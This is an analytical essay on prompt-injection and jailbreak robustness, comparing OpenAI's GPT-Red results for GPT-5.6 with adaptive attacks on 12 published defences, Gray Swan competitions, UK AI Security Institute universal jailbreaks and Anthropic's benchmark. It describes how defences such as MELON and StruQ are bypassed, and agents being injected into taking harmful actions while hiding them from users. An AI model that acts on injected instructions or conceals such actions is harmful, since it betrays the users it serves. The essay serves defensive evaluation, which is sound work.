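In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated search. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and ran it with a large computing budget. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

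| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
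| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

The three training-based defences, which are the most relevant to GPT-5.6, did no better than the rest. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and Li and colleagues found a similar rate. But Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time on 80 cases from the same benchmark. StruQ failed completely, which was worse than Jia and colleagues had found when they retested it.

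Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image classifiers. Training made those classifiers truly robust only when the attacker kept searching for new attacks as the model learned, and only against the kinds of attack included in that search.

The models GPT-Red trained against learned this way, but Wallace and colleagues seem to have trained GPT-5.6 on a more fixed set of attacks that GPT-Red had already produced. Those attacks were far stronger and more varied than the ones used to train StruQ, so GPT-5.6 should hold up much better. But it may share some of StruQ's weakness to attackers who use different methods.

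The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The attack search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that companies tell human red-teamers about every defence in the system. Testers who have only the public product may miss weaknesses that a well-informed attacker would find.

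The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one person succeeded.

Differences in scoring and attackers may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Nasr and colleagues counted a challenge as beaten if anyone in a large crowd beat it, and their search program was a different attacker from GPT-Red. A crowd can succeed through one person's unusual idea even if most of its members do worse than a machine. Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red paper, so OpenAI's team included someone who had worked on the crowd study.

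### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers whom the developer didn't choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by revealing a patient's medical records. The competition covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, and the organisers hid the models' names. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Automated judges graded the attacks, and government experts could review appeals.

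More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4% of attempts. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% because they divide by sessions instead of attempts. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Anthropic's models were the most robust overall, and more capable models were not consistently safer.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. In OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, GPT-Red also succeeded far more often with indirect injections than with direct ones. The two sets of rates aren't comparable, but the outside results support treating indirect injection as the harder problem.

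Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks and ran it on 19 models. A single attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already succeeded against at least one model, so the rates better reflect what a skilled attacker with a good collection could achieve than what an average attacker could.

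*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition, the one OpenAI copied for its GPT-Red tests. The competition ran in the last quarter of 2025 and offered $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

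| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were also among the more robust models. But participants broke even Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate in the table, at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model also accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, which suggests that the attackers were not running out of ideas.

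The participants had some advantages over real attackers because they could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had to work in a single turn. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning for most of the models, which could have changed how well the models resisted attacks. Effort was uneven, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

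The team also tried 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model on every model. Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked against Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost perfectly robust.

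To avoid helping criminals, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and failed against every closed model in the study. Outside researchers who used only those attacks to test GPT-5.6 would learn very little. However, the team offers to run the full benchmark on request, and it published the test environments so that researchers can write their own attacks.

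The competition was only partly independent of the companies whose models it tested. The paper's authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and one of them, Xiangyu Qi of OpenAI, also worked on GPT-Red. Each company received the attacks on its own models and could use them to make those models more robust. But the companies didn't choose the attackers, and the paper reports failures for every company.

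### How OpenAI's copy differs from a live competition

OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of this second competition, replacing the attacks people had written with new ones from GPT-Red. The scenarios had been designed with outsiders, which makes the test more credible than one OpenAI had invented alone. But OpenAI supplied the attacker, ran the target and graded the results, so the test lacked the main benefit of a competition, which is that strangers try attacks the developer hasn't thought of.

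The comparison between GPT-Red and people is also not fully direct. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, and some had little experience. GPT-Red worked through the scenarios it was given and had a tool for testing its drafts.

It is also unclear how OpenAI calculated the 13% success rate for people attacking GPT-5.1. It could be the share of scenarios that people broke, as OpenAI's announcement implies, or the success rate of a selected set of their attacks. It can't be the share of attempts that succeeded in the live competition, because no model's rate there was higher than 8.5%.

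The requirement to hide the attack from the user could matter even more. In the live competition, robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of attempts, but only 24% to 46% of those cases met the requirements for the final reply. Without those requirements, success rates would have been roughly two to four times as high. Wallace and colleagues' description of their copy doesn't mention concealment. If they left it out, GPT-Red's task was easier than the human participants', and its success rate against GPT-5.6 would overstate how often an attack goes unnoticed.

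A live competition with GPT-5.6 as a target would avoid these problems and show whether people can find attacks that GPT-Red misses.

### Outside tests for jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks before its release. The security firm Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card, writes that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. The institute developed some of these within hours, and they worked throughout long tasks such as searching for software vulnerabilities. Unlike some jailbreaks, they didn't seem to make the model less capable.

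OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks the institute reported and added protections against them. The institute expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's claims about GPT-Red, which concern prompt injection. But a company that chose GPT-5.6 because it resists injections could still have a serious problem with users who want help with hacking.

Models have been vulnerable for years to attacks spread over several messages. Li, Han and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. More recently, the testing company Promptfoo found that its jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and up to 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns, VentureBeat reports. GPT-Red has had less practice with such attacks, so outside tests are especially valuable.

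### Outside tests for prompt injection

The most useful outside figures on GPT-5.6's resistance to injection are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the main results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. These results come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the news site TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work in many situations. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

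An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 20.8% chance against GPT-5.5. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so it could miss a modest improvement. But it showed almost no drop between the two models, whereas OpenAI's own test showed GPT-Red's success rate falling with every release.

The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked differently in this benchmark than in OpenAI's own tests. The table shows the success rates of indirect injections in the benchmark and in two of those tests.

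| Model | OpenAI's search and function-calling attacks | GPT-Red, per query | Anthropic's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.4% | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.3% | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A different model comes first on each test, and the order in the last column is the reverse of the order against GPT-Red. The models' results against GPT-Red differ by less than one percentage point, so that order may mean little, but the gap between Sol and Luna on Anthropic's benchmark is much larger. Someone who chose Luna for an email agent because it did best against GPT-Red could have picked the most vulnerable of the three.

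A single attempt on Anthropic's benchmark succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, close to GPT-Red's 3.77%. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since GPT-Red could adjust its attacks to the model and the benchmark's attacks were fixed. The benchmark also gives a result for repeated attempts, which OpenAI didn't publish for GPT-Red. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20.0%, so Sol's weakness is concentrated in some of the scenarios.

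GPT-5.6 may have improved much more against GPT-Red than on this benchmark for several reasons. It may have learned to resist GPT-Red's techniques more than prompt injection in general. The benchmark's designers chose attacks that work widely, which may exploit weaknesses that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 share. GPT-5.5 had also already trained on attacks from an earlier version of GPT-Red, so the easier gains may have come before GPT-5.6. Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI may have run the models with different settings.

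Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and had a commercial interest in the results, which put Opus 5 ahead of every other model. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% for 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company. Anthropic may also have trained Claude on similar attacks, since Gray Swan's earlier competition gave each company the attacks on its own models. These are good reasons to be careful with the gap between Anthropic and its rivals, but they matter less for the comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5, which are both OpenAI models.

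OpenAI's later figures also suggest that Anthropic didn't exaggerate Sol's weakness. Sol's Gray Swan result in the GPT-6 Astra system card, 27.0% within 15 attempts, is higher than the 20.0% Anthropic reported. If both companies used the same benchmark, a change in version or settings shifted the result by seven points, far more than the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5.

Astra clearly improves on Sol both on that benchmark and against GPT-Red, although the improvement is much larger against GPT-Red. These results are much better evidence of a general improvement than OpenAI has for GPT-5.6, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red.

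### What outsiders knew, and when

No outside group appears to have published a measurement of GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection before OpenAI announced the GPT-Red results on 15 July. Anthropic published its figures nine days later, at about the same time as the GPT-Red paper, and it isn't clear which appeared first.

Few people seem to have connected the two sets of results. When TechRepublic wrote on 5 August that independent testing was still needed to see how well OpenAI's results applied elsewhere, Anthropic's card had already been public for 12 days. The tests in that card were a start, but they only replayed fixed attacks. No outside group seems to have published a search for prompt injections designed specifically to break GPT-5.6, which is the kind of test that defeated the 12 defences.

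Once a model is on sale, anyone can run such a search without the developer's paper, by building a test agent and attacking it within the company's terms of use. The paper helps readers understand why a model resists attack and judge whether the developer's own tests were fair. Its results aren't independent, because all of its authors work at OpenAI.

Informal attempts are harder to interpret. On 26 June, the day OpenAI published its card for the GPT-5.6 preview, Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and typical of future ones, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.05%. Willison agreed that training against injections appears to make them much harder to carry out, but warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advised against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible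 damage. That advice still makes sense for GPT-5.6, given the results on Anthropic's benchmark.

### The case for and against announcing early

OpenAI had good reasons to announce its results before the paper was ready. Companies were already connecting GPT-5.6 to email and files, and OpenAI used the announcement to warn them that injections remained a threat. It also gave other developers early notice of fake chain-of-thought attacks. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses GPT-Red had found in the vending-machine agent, and new safeguards were already in testing by then.

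Secrecy about the attacker is reasonable too, because GPT-Red can break many models that people still use.

The disadvantage is that customers may act on claims nobody can check. A company that reads "0.05%" might give an agent access to its accounts before anyone has tested the model independently. If the figure later proves to apply mainly to one attacker and one kind of injection, the company will already have taken the risk. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument for publishing their attack methods. They accept that criminals could misuse the methods, but think letting people rely on defences that only look robust would be more dangerous.

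However, most of the evidence can be published without revealing attack details. For example, OpenAI could have published the capability and over-refusal scores on 15 July.

In Gray Swan's second competition, the organisers kept most of the attacks private but gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes, which is a practical compromise. OpenAI could let those institutes run GPT-Red on OpenAI's own models, or on other companies' models, and publish the success rates. It could also let them compare GPT-Red's attacks with human-written ones to see which techniques GPT-Red never uses.

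### What a robustness report should include

Nasr and colleagues make recommendations that are a good basis for judging a developer's report. They advise against relying on small, fixed sets of attacks. They recommend that developers use strong automated attackers but not treat surviving them as proof of security. They also recommend tests by people who know how the defences work, and warn that automated graders make mistakes and can be exploited by attackers.

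OpenAI used a strong automated attacker in its work on GPT-5.6 and made some effort to correct grading errors. But the GPT-Red paper reports no new human attacks on GPT-5.6, and therefore no test in which experts could adjust their injections to the finished model.

A developer that uses outside testers should also say whether they chose their own attacks, which protections were switched on, how long they had and whether they were free to publish. It should list every outside test it commissioned, including those that went badly, so that readers can tell whether it has singled out the best result. If it tries to fix a weakness after a test, it should let the same testers try again with new attacks, because blocking the reported ones may leave the underlying weakness in place.
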